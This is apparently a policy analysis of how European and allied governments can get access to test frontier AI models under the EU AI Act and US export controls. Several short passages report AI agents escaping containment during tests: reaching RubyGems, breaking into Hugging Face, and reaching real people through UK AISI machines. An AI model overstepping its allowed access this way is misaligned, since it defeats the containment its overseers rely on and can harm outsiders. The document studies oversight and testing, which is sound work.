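The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. GGI notes that Anthropic has signed it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show that it complies in some other way.

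Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for suitable evaluators and could not find any.

The Code is therefore the closest thing in EU law to a commitment to test models before release, but it doesn't require developers to give a government access. The developer chooses the evaluators and can meet the commitment by hiring a private firm, without ever showing the model to the AI Office or DE-AISI.

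The AI Office gets reports instead. A signatory must finish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and handles risks, at least two weeks before release. It must also send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, tests and safeguards. That report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore know the company's general procedures before release but not learn what the new model can do until the day it comes out.

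An office that depends on developers' reports can miss incidents that developers fail to report. Soares writes that OpenAI didn't submit a report the Act required after an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

### A model released only to Americans

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that is very good at hacking and supplies it only to organisations in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If no version of the model is on sale in Europe, the developer has not placed it on the EU market and has no duty to send the AI Office a report on the model or let officials test it. The AI Office can ask, but the developer can refuse without risking a fine.

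Someone could still use the model to attack a hospital in Hamburg. The Act also covers cases where people in the EU use an AI system's output. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS finds it unclear whether such an attack would bring a model under the Act on this basis. The provision looks like a weak basis for demanding access, because it concerns AI systems rather than the models inside them, and the victim of a cyberattack is hardly using the output.

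The AI Office may have a much better argument if the developer also sells the same model as another product. Mythos 5.1, for example, was the same model as Fable 5.1, which was on general sale. If European customers could buy Fable 5.1, the underlying model was already on the EU market, and the AI Office could have requested access to it without safeguards, since Anthropic's own employees presumably had such access. This would have given the AI Office much of what UK AISI was missing, though only after release. Cornelißen notes that the Commission has declined to say which versions of these models are available in the EU.

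A model can also reach Europe through an American customer. If a New York bank lets its Frankfurt office use the model, the developer may have supplied it for use on the EU market.

Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office could struggle to get access in time. If it spent three weeks waiting for documents, three weeks consulting the Board and three weeks waiting for the developer to comply, testing would begin on day 63. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 on day 69, so this schedule would have left six days to test the model before its replacement. The AI Office could save time by citing a systemic risk, because it would not first have to find the documents insufficient.

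### What if US law forbids compliance?

Now suppose the model is on sale in Europe and the Commission demands a version without safeguards. The US Commerce Department tells the developer that it needs a licence to give that version to foreigners, and does not grant one.

If the European Union requires access and the United States forbids it, the developer cannot obey both. The Commission's implementing regulation contains no exception for conflicting foreign law, so refusing would risk a European fine, and complying could lead to criminal penalties in the United States. Most companies would probably obey their home government, because they can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, while their executives and engineers live in the country that might prosecute them.

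The Commission would have some room to avoid a confrontation. When it sets a deadline, it has to consider "all relevant elements of fact and law". It can also extend the deadline if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons, which might well include a pending licence application. If the US government refused the licence, the Commission could fine the developer or restrict the model in Europe. Either would put pressure on the company, and perhaps on Washington, but European testers still would not have the model.

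An order as broad as the one in June, which covered every foreigner, would prevent much of this conflict. If Washington issued one before a model's launch, the model would never reach the EU market, and the Commission would have no clear right to see it. The conflict is sharpest when Washington allows a developer to sell a model in Europe but not to let foreign officials test it in depth.

An informal request from the White House, like the one in September about Britain, would leave the developer with a much weaker excuse, because it could not tell the Commission that American law prevented it from complying. It would have to choose whether to refuse the Commission or the White House.

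The Commission might be able to avoid a US restriction by appointing an American organisation to run the tests in the United States. The implementing regulation does not reserve this work for Europeans, and the June order restricted who could receive the models but did not restrict who could read about them. However, the Commission has to consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months, and many of the most experienced American evaluators probably have. The US government could also write its next order to cover detailed test results.

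### How could a German institute take part?

DE-AISI cannot use any of the Commission's powers, because the Act does not give them to national bodies and the institute has no regulatory mandate. Germany can still influence when the Commission uses them. It has a seat on the Board that the AI Office must consult. Pralle and colleagues note that the Bundesnetzagentur, one of DE-AISI's two parent agencies, can also ask the Commission to act when it needs help supervising AI products in Germany. Such a request would not entitle either agency to examine the model.

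German researchers could get closer to access through the EU's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and some work for organisations linked to the public sector, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. A majority of the panel can issue a formal alert about a model, which allows the AI Office to evaluate it, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. A DE-AISI researcher on the panel could therefore help start an evaluation and then take part in it.

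The institute itself might also apply when the Commission calls for outside experts. The selection rules refer to an expert's ownership, management and staff, which suggests that organisations are eligible. The AI Office might welcome the help because its evaluation unit is small.

But this would be an awkward way for Germany to learn about a model. Outside experts have to keep the developer's secrets, so DE-AISI's testers could find a serious flaw on the Commission's behalf and be unable to give German ministers the details. Under the rule on contracts, success in getting voluntary access may also make DE-AISI harder to appoint. If it signed a testing agreement with OpenAI, as it presumably hopes to, the Commission would have to weigh that agreement when deciding whether the institute was independent enough to evaluate any developer's model, though the agreement would not automatically disqualify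 it.

A developer could also choose DE-AISI as one of its outside evaluators under the Code of Practice. The institute could then test a model before release and negotiate in advance what it could tell the German government. But it would still need the developer's consent.

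## Does regulating AI companies weaken a government's claim to access?

There is little evidence that any government has lost access to AI models because it regulated the companies that make them. Britain has no general AI law and has had the best access of any foreign government, but other countries with light rules have no confirmed access. The EU has one of the strictest AI laws in the world and has received several restricted models. The US government took a developer's newest products off the market in June, yet it sees more unreleased models than anyone else.

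Critics nevertheless think governments have weakened their own case for access. Some say Europe regulates American developers and then asks them for favours. Others say Europe regulated its own AI industry until it was irrelevant and now needs foreign models. Europeans complain that Washington restricts its developers while expecting to see their models first and decide who sees them next.

### Rules first, favours later

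Ieva Ilves makes the most careful case against Brussels in CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*. She advises Ukraine's digital ministry and the Finnish cybersecurity company WithSecure. If Anthropic had put the original Mythos on the European market, it would have had to document and test the model or risk large fines. The company may have avoided those duties by keeping Mythos in a closed preview. Ilves therefore calls Europe's exclusion "a rational choice".

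In April 2026 Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said that if Europe wanted to be America's partner in AI, "you got to stop punishing the companies" that could bring it data centres and hardware, according to The Star's *US envoy warns EU won't win AI race 'bringing others down'* (2026). Four months earlier, just before the EU fined Elon Musk's X, he had complained that the only substantial fines so far had hit American companies, as Bloomberg's *US Ambassador Slams EU Tech Rules as Musk's X Hit With Fine* (2025) reported. Puzder was not talking about model testing, but his reasoning applies there too, because a company that expects an EU fine has less reason to volunteer its models for testing.

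Ilves is inferring Anthropic's motive, since the company did not give this reason. Her argument also explains the lack of use access better than the lack of testing access. Supplying Mythos to a bank in Frankfurt could well have counted as placing it on the EU market, but letting a few officials examine it on Anthropic's own servers looks much less like selling a product.

OpenAI faced the same law, but in May it approached the Commission on its own initiative and offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic had produced no result. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, avoided saying whether the Commission had requested Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic refused.

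The timing doesn't fit well either. The Commission could not fine a developer under these rules until 2 August. If fines were the main obstacle, access should have become harder after that date, but ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September. This is only a rough test, because the US government's controls had delayed that model's distribution over the summer.

Companies have kept AI products out of Europe and blamed its laws. In 2024 Apple delayed Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple and Meta were withholding products from customers, however, and no developer appears to have publicly cited European regulation as its reason for refusing a model to government testers. A company negotiating with the Commission might prefer to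 keep such a reason private.

Light regulation does not seem to bring access. Japan, India and Australia regulate AI more lightly than the EU, but none of them has confirmed access to a restricted model. Ilves attributes Britain's success to its secure testing operation and its close relationship with Washington. A country can have both with or without an AI law. Britain also has light rules, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it in September. The June order shut out foreign governments, companies and individuals alike (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*), regardless of how their countries regulated AI.

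Washington could still be punishing Europe for its rules without admitting it. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes tariff threats and diplomatic pressure aimed at changing European digital laws, so American officials clearly connect regulation with other issues such as trade. But they have cited security and the developers' nationality as their reasons for restricting models. Relations have also soured for reasons unrelated to AI. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, traces the turning point for European officials to the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland early in the year.

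Ilves does not want Europe to abandon regulation. She recommends a secure European testing laboratory and a restricted route within the AI Act, so that officials could evaluate a model with dangerous cyber capabilities without triggering broad public disclosure. She points out that postponing fines would not build a laboratory, so her proposals seem a better response.

### Did regulation leave Europe dependent?

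*Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry — but Plenty of New AI Rules* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative American site Townhall, makes the charge in its title. It also blames strict European data-centre rules.

Some Germans have a milder version of the same worry. In a statement to the Bundestag, Kilian (2026) warned that the details of Germany's implementing law would help determine whether the AI Act held back innovation at many smaller companies, which have no legal department. Two days before enforcement began, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, complained that too many questions were still open, according to Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026).

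Regulation can hurt small companies most because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose compliance costs €2 million a year. A company with €20 billion in turnover would spend 0.01 per cent of it on compliance, while one with €10 million would spend 20 per cent. European rules written with large American companies in mind could therefore protect those companies from smaller European competitors.

This is a reasonable argument about companies that build products on top of AI models. It is weaker for frontier models, because the AI Act's strictest duties for models apply only above a very high threshold of computing power. A start-up that cannot afford such a training run does not have to meet them.

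The timing also weakens the critics' argument. Europe was already behind when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But older laws could have contributed, particularly the EU's data protection rules of 2018, and investors may have anticipated the Act before it applied.

Britain offers a partial check because it left the EU before the AI Act and never adopted an equivalent, though it kept the EU's data protection rules. It has no independent frontier developer either. DeepMind was founded in London, but Google bought it in 2014, which suggests that Britain lacked capital more than freedom to innovate.

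Two German industry groups, eco and KI Bundesverband, also emphasise capital. Their *Ein KI-Ökosystem für Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* blames tax obstacles to venture capital in Europe. In the United States, by contrast, early investments produced successful companies that put their profits into new ones for decades, which eventually paid for web search, smartphones, cloud computing and AI. The groups would gain from lighter regulation as well as from lower taxes on investment, so their emphasis on capital here is notable.

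Computing power and talent probably matter too. Puzder himself says that Europe needs American data centres and hardware. American developers recruit researchers from around the world, and the foreign employees who lost access to Anthropic's models in June included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. Talent is hard to separate from money, because researchers tend to go where they get high pay and enough chips to test their ideas.

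Regulation can add to these problems, for example by slowing data centre construction, so it may be partly to blame. The German Marshall Fund concludes that the barriers "transcend regulation" and exist at every stage of the AI industry. That seems right, though nobody in this debate has measured how much each barrier contributed.

Since June, some Europeans have even presented regulation as an advantage. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) describes an Austrian hope that legal stability will attract leading AI companies now that American politics has disrupted Anthropic. Toma doubts, however, that rules can replace American computing power. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, similarly argues that EU regulation offers certainty, contrasting "one AI Act for 450 million people" with the patchwork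 of American state laws.

Even if regulation caused Europe's lag, that would be a reason to change its economic policy. Europeans would be just as exposed to a dangerous model, and their governments would have just as much reason to test one. The lag does weaken those governments' bargaining position, however. The German government, for example, currently has nothing comparable to offer in exchange for access to an American model. If a German company built a frontier model, American officials would presumably want to examine it, and the German government could ask for access in return.

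### Washington's own restrictions

European officials complained more loudly after the June order. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

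Europeans can fairly point to a double standard. American officials object when the EU regulates American products sold in Europe. Yet in June they took two of those products away from European customers overnight, with "absolutely no European say at all", as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) puts it. Three months later the White House wanted to review new models before Britain could test them.

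The public record supports most of this complaint, but the charge of discrimination is weaker because the June order treated allies and rivals alike. Allies have better grounds to object to being treated the same as rivals. There is also no public sign that the US government has demanded early access to European developers' models, so to date it has claimed control only over American ones.

The US government's experience also counts against the idea that regulation reduces a government's access. After the June order, Anthropic promised US agencies better access than they had before. Few governments could repeat this, because Anthropic's offices and most important employees are in the United States. But the US case suggests that a government's leverage over a developer matters more than how gently it treats the company. The EU has weaker but still considerable leverage through its market.

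European leaders have mostly responded by appealing to common interests and trying to depend less on the United States. At the G7 summit, Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides "use each other's trusted technology" and have interconnected financial systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. On this view, giving Europeans access also helps protect Americans, since an attack on a Frankfurt bank could spread to New York. In July, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for stronger safeguards and for Europe to build its own AI industry faster, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026) reported. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, also links the June shutoff to Europe's growing desire for AI sovereignty.

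### When is testing a favour?

A state may set rules for products sold in its market. A German carmaker has to meet American safety standards to sell cars in the United States, and American regulators owe it nothing in return. If a company sells a model in Europe, the Commission's demand to examine it is likewise a condition of doing business there.

The complaint about favours is stronger before a model is released, or when its developer doesn't offer it in Europe. The EU's legal claim to access is then disputed or absent, and DE-AISI has no legal claim in any case. Europeans therefore have to persuade the developer, who can fairly consider how they have treated it.

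Even then, testing can benefit the developer by finding faults that its own staff missed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to examine AI models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he proposes has been European law since August 2025. Amodei may disagree with the Commission about the details, but he evidently doesn't see outside testing as a punishment.

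Legal duties can also secure access that voluntary cooperation does not. A tester that relies on voluntary access may lose it if the developer changes its mind or the White House asks it to end the arrangement. A legal duty also applies to a company's competitors, so the most cooperative developer no longer carries a burden that the others avoid. CEPS thinks the EU mostly has the law it needs but lacks the staff to evaluate models itself. ENISA had to spend weeks asking for a place in Project Glasswing.

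A legal order is less useful for getting a company's help. The Commission can demand a model and a list of documents, but it has to know what to ask for. OpenAI's engineers explained their safeguards to UK AISI in regular meetings, but it would be hard to force an engineer to volunteer, for example, that a filter performs badly in Portuguese.

### Testers who cannot punish

Germany has chosen an institute without regulatory powers, as Bitkom wanted. Pralle and colleagues report that industry groups argued for keeping regulation separate from the institute's work because they believe this will make developers more willing to trust it.

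Suppose a developer knows of a weakness in its safeguards and could be fined €600 million under the AI Act. If telling a regulator raised the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be €6 million, and the company's lawyers would probably advise its engineers to answer only the questions they were asked. If the company instead told a tester who could neither impose a fine nor pass the information to someone who could, it could get help fixing the weakness without that risk.

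Experience abroad partly supports this argument. UK AISI has no power to punish companies and has had unusually deep access. But developers also give their models to CAISI, which belongs to, and assesses risks for, the department that cut off Anthropic's models in June. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, and Regnier named the AI Office as one possible recipient. Separating access from enforcement therefore isn't always necessary, but it probably matters more for a German institute, which has neither a home government's leverage nor a record of good work.

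The German government has weakened its promise by building the institute partly inside the Federal Network Agency, BNetzA. The clash was foreseeable, because the digital ministry's draft law, BMDS (2025), had made the agency Germany's default market surveillance authority under the AI Act nine months before the National Security Council approved the institute.

BNetzA cannot itself fine the developer of a general-purpose model, but Pralle and colleagues identify an indirect risk. A developer might tell DE-AISI in confidence that certain prompts defeat its model's safeguards. BNetzA might later investigate a German chatbot built on that model and, because of the warning, ask the Commission to use its powers against the developer. The developer's confidential disclosure would then have started the case, even though DE-AISI itself enforced nothing.

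Their remedy, sharing only general findings with BNetzA and the BSI, may be hard to carry out. So few companies build frontier models that a general finding could easily identify one of them. And if the same officials test models and supervise the market, they will still know what they learned in one role when they act in the other.

A strict barrier would also obstruct the formal route from evaluation to action that Wählisch wants, and could leave a government knowing about an urgent danger but bound by its promise not to use the information. Parliament could instead bar regulators from using what developers voluntarily share with the institute, except when there is an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure. The BSI could still warn hospitals about a new method of attack without revealing which company's model had found it or how that company's safeguards worked.

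The conflict will probably limit what developers tell DE-AISI more than it deters them from cooperating. The Commission can already demand a developer's own test results, so sharing them with a German institute adds little legal risk. Developers risk more by making informal remarks or revealing weaknesses the Commission would not have known to ask about, which are also among the most useful things a tester can learn. OpenAI registered its support for the institute a week after BNetzA publicly described its own role in enforcing the Act, so that role does not seem to have deterred the company.

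## Should a developer's home government have a veto over foreign testing?

A home government has a strong case for controlling copies of a dangerous model and a reasonable one for testing it first. Its case for an open-ended veto is much weaker when allied officials test a model that stays on the developer's servers. Allies could get more reliable access while the home government keeps some control, but most ways of doing this still need Washington's agreement.

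### Why a government might want a veto

Governments control weapons exports to keep dangerous equipment away from people who would misuse it, and a model that can attack software raises a similar concern. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that attackers could use a model like Mythos to shut down hospitals or freeze payment networks.

But countries that export weapons usually license sales to their allies instead of refusing them. The US government also let Anthropic sell Fable 5.1 to the general public, although it was the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. If officials thought the underlying model was close to a weapon, they were relying heavily on those safeguards, which is a reason to let more testers try to break them.

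Each extra institute that tests a model is another place where a password or a method of bypassing safeguards could leak. If every institute had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one such leak among ten institutes would be almost 10 per cent a year. The July 2026 incident at UK AISI showed that even an experienced institute can lose control of a test.

But developers already accept this kind of risk for other purposes. Anthropic planned to expand Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, and one more institute adds little to that number, even if its testers need a less protected version than other members get. Keeping a model in its home country doesn't guarantee containment either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests.

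The home government may also need time to repair its systems. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Vice President JD Vance warned AI executives that attackers using models like Mythos could cripple small banks, hospitals and water treatment plants faster than local governments could respond. This is a good reason to delay a public release, but a weaker reason to delay testing by allies, who are very unlikely to carry out such attacks and might find safeguard flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit.

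An American official could reply that UK AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. So a software flaw found in a test could reach British intelligence. But the United States already shares intelligence with GCHQ, and a developer could forbid testers to use the model on real software.

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different people different levels of access, because developers can then vet the experts, control the environment they work in and settle in advance who is liable for an accident. It objects to the lack of accountability, since nobody outside knows the criteria and a country that is refused access cannot appeal. The arguments for different levels of access support putting conditions on testing, but a developer could impose most of those conditions without giving its government a veto.

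### Why allies object

American and German hospitals run much of the same software, so a model that can break into one can probably break into the other. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash. US officials could answer that allies need only the findings, which Washington can pass on. That might work for a warning about one flaw, but allies would have to trust the Americans to look for the dangers that matter to allies and report what they found.

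CAISI, the US institute, does not claim to be neutral. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI's international work promotes practices that "reflect American values" and that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". There is no public evidence that CAISI has suppressed a finding. But a government has a motive to play down a model's faults if it wants its companies to sell AI abroad, or to exaggerate them if it is fighting the developer in court.

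A second government's tests would help expose either kind of distortion. Foreign testers can be biased too, especially if their country is building a rival model, so American tests are a useful check on theirs. Private evaluators could provide some of this independence without involving a foreign state. But when METR examined Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

Allies also have to defend themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe access to frontier AI as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. They consider this a serious security problem, but mostly a future one, because basic failings such as unpatched systems still account for most successful intrusions. The German government could therefore do a lot to protect its hospitals without a frontier model. The need for self-defence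 is also mainly a reason to let allies use frontier models rather than test them.

The US government may want its head start for cyberattacks as well as repairs. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA's director also decides which models the US voluntary framework covers, so the NSA helps control early access to a technology it reportedly uses to attack.

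Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could hand foreign sales to Chinese developers. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. But this is mostly an argument against cutting off paying customers, as the Commerce Department did in June. If Washington blocked only a few dozen government testers, companies abroad could still buy American models, and many probably would.

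### Does it matter where the model runs?

If a developer sends a model's weights to a foreign government, neither the developer nor Washington can reliably get them back. Someone who steals a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely. Comparing the model to a controlled weapon is persuasive here, and a home government could reasonably insist on approving each transfer.

Testing on the developer's servers is much easier to control. The developer can approve individual testers, limit how much they use the model and cut off their access if something goes wrong. A dishonest tester could still misuse the model while logged in or keep a working way to bypass its safeguards, but could not take a copy of the model.

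Testing a hosted model involves the institute's own machines as well as the developer's servers. UK AISI is not known to have held the weights of Mythos 5 in July, yet agents running on the model reached real people through the institute's test machines. A US official would therefore have good reason to ask how a foreign institute controls its internet connections and who watches its tests. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how people deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. A home government could set containment standards and let every institute that met them test hosted models.

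Close supervision would conflict with Britain's wish to keep its tests secret from developers. An institute could instead keep complete logs itself and share them with the developer or US officials only after an incident.

Hosted testing doesn't fully answer the argument about time, because a tester with a login could still look for flaws in American software. That might justify a delay of a week or two while US agencies start their own work, but it does not justify keeping allied testers out until launch.

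### Do open-weight rivals make a hold pointless?

The US government can hold back American models but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration left open models out of its framework. Joseph Hoefer, a policy consultant, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

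Test results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, give some idea of how much a hold can achieve. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking skills, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41.

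On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal would have to get past the American safeguards first, so the practical gap is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

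A hold can still give US agencies time to start repairs. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as UK AISI estimated in July, a 30-day delay covers between a seventh and a quarter of that gap. Permanently refusing an ally achieves much less, because anyone will be able to download a similar model within a year.

Open-weight models also strengthen the case for allied testing. If Washington keeps allied testers out, it gives them less warning of what criminals will soon be able to download and does not slow Moonshot down.

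### Five possible arrangements

Governments and researchers have suggested several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The table shows who would have to agree to each one and what it might have changed in 2026.

| Arrangement | Who must consent | What it would have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of trusted partners | The US government, and the developer for each model | UK AISI could have kept access during the June order; DE-AISI only if listed |
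| Parallel testing with a fixed deadline | The US government and the developer | British testers could have started on Mythos 5.1 before its launch |
| Joint tests through the international network | The developer and, in practice, the US government | Probably little, unless the network had begun testing unreleased models |
| Sharing results but not models | The institute with the results, and the developer for confidential details | Allies could have seen American findings on Mythos 5.1 |
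| Mandatory independent testing | Lawmakers in the United States, or in the EU for models sold there | Perhaps nothing for Britain, since a private evaluator might have been enough |

The US government has published a partner list before. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", since rescinded, sorted countries into three groups to control exports of chips and model weights, and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A list for testing could name institutes instead of countries, which would avoid the objection US officials raised at the G7 to exempting a whole country.

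Officials could still remove an institute overnight, or add one as a reward in trade talks. Chatham House also fears that a trusted partners scheme would increase worries about a gap between countries with access and those without. Publication would at least let an excluded institute see who made the decision.

A fixed deadline would make it harder for officials to delay testing by not responding. For example, a developer could notify US officials and foreign institutes on the same day, and the institutes could begin testing ten days later unless the US government sent a written objection naming the risk. The rule would have to cover models released only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, or developers could avoid it by launching that way. It would fail if officials objected every time, and a small institute like DE-AISI might still not finish before release. But it would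 address the US government's concern about time and give allies a date they could plan around.

### What the international network can do

Joint testing could take place through the international network of safety institutes, which dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany belongs only through the EU. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

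The network's members have published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of several languages and cyber skills in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published joint test.

That third test shows what the network does well. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a part led by Singapore that used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, none of them German, to check whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two other models judged the results, and people checked their judgements. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, usually by being too lenient. An institute that relied on automated judges would therefore make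 an agent look safer than it was.

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cyber tests on two open-source models, so they needed no one's permission. The official report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), says the aim was to improve testing methods and the models' results were not the main focus. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This work would help DE-AISI, but it gives no member a right to test an unreleased model.

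Taking part in a joint test does not necessarily mean running the model either. Adan and colleagues recorded each member's role and found that the institutes that led a test also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

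For unreleased models, joint testing could save developers work by replacing several negotiations with one. But a network that includes the United States would struggle to go ahead if Washington objected, and the other members might end up testing only the models Washington allowed. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the test and have the right to publish. Developers may find it hard to accept so many testers before a launch.

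### Sharing results instead of models

Governments could share findings more easily than models. The signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which Government.nl published, agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Nine countries signed, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, as did nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. Germany is not on the published list of signatories either.

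The findings a defender most needs are often too sensitive to publish. Canada's institute argues for sharing as much as possible while withholding details of jailbreaks and the data used in cyber and weapons tests. These exceptions are sensible, but they may leave a German official knowing that a model is dangerous without knowing what to repair. A confidential channel between institutes would help. Germany and France have agreed that their institutes will cooperate. On 24 November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an international AI defence centre, whose aims include sharing good practice (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense*, 2026).

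An institute without access to the model could also write tests for an institute that has it. DE-AISI might build a simulated German factory, send it to UK AISI or CAISI and get back the scores and transcripts. Kenya's part in the third joint test worked much like this. The German government would learn something about its own risks without handling the model, but its testers could not follow up a surprising result themselves. If Washington stopped Britain from testing a model, Germany would also have to rely on American testers.

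### Would a duty to test help?

Three days before Politico reported the White House's request to hold models back from Britain, a group of governments called for mandatory testing. Finland and Norway started the initiative, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed it for Germany. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it by 22 September. Neither the United States nor China had signed, and the demands are not legally binding, according to *KI unter Kontrolle* (Ben, 2026).

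The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when models reach dangerous capabilities.

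Under the call, a developer could hire a private evaluator, as the EU's Code of Practice already allows, and still refuse government testers such as DE-AISI. Anthropic gave METR early access to Mythos 5.1, so it might have met a simple legal duty to use an outside evaluator while keeping the model from Britain. A law would help foreign governments more if it required separate tests for each major danger, including cyberattacks, and made the developer send the results to countries where the model could cause harm.

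Germany's digital ministry said in September that effective international oversight had to include the United States and China, and that it would raise the issue at the G7, according to Anadolu Agency's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*. Some of the companies backed the Paris Declaration, but it required less of them. They promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so they could keep choosing their testers much as before.

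For the next year or two, the most practical choice is probably a published list of institutes combined with a short deadline for US objections. The administration and the developers could agree to both without a treaty or a new law. The next administration could cancel them just as easily, so mandatory testing is still worth pursuing.

### Would European models solve the problem?

Europe could also build its own frontier models. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including the defence manufacturer BAE Systems, plans a "fully sovereign" one. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool their computing power, energy, talent and data. An earlier blueprint from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests sharing the expensive first stage of training and concentrating on research that doesn't depend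 on matching the largest companies' scale. It also argues that there is a market for especially reliable AI in industries that need to control their tools.

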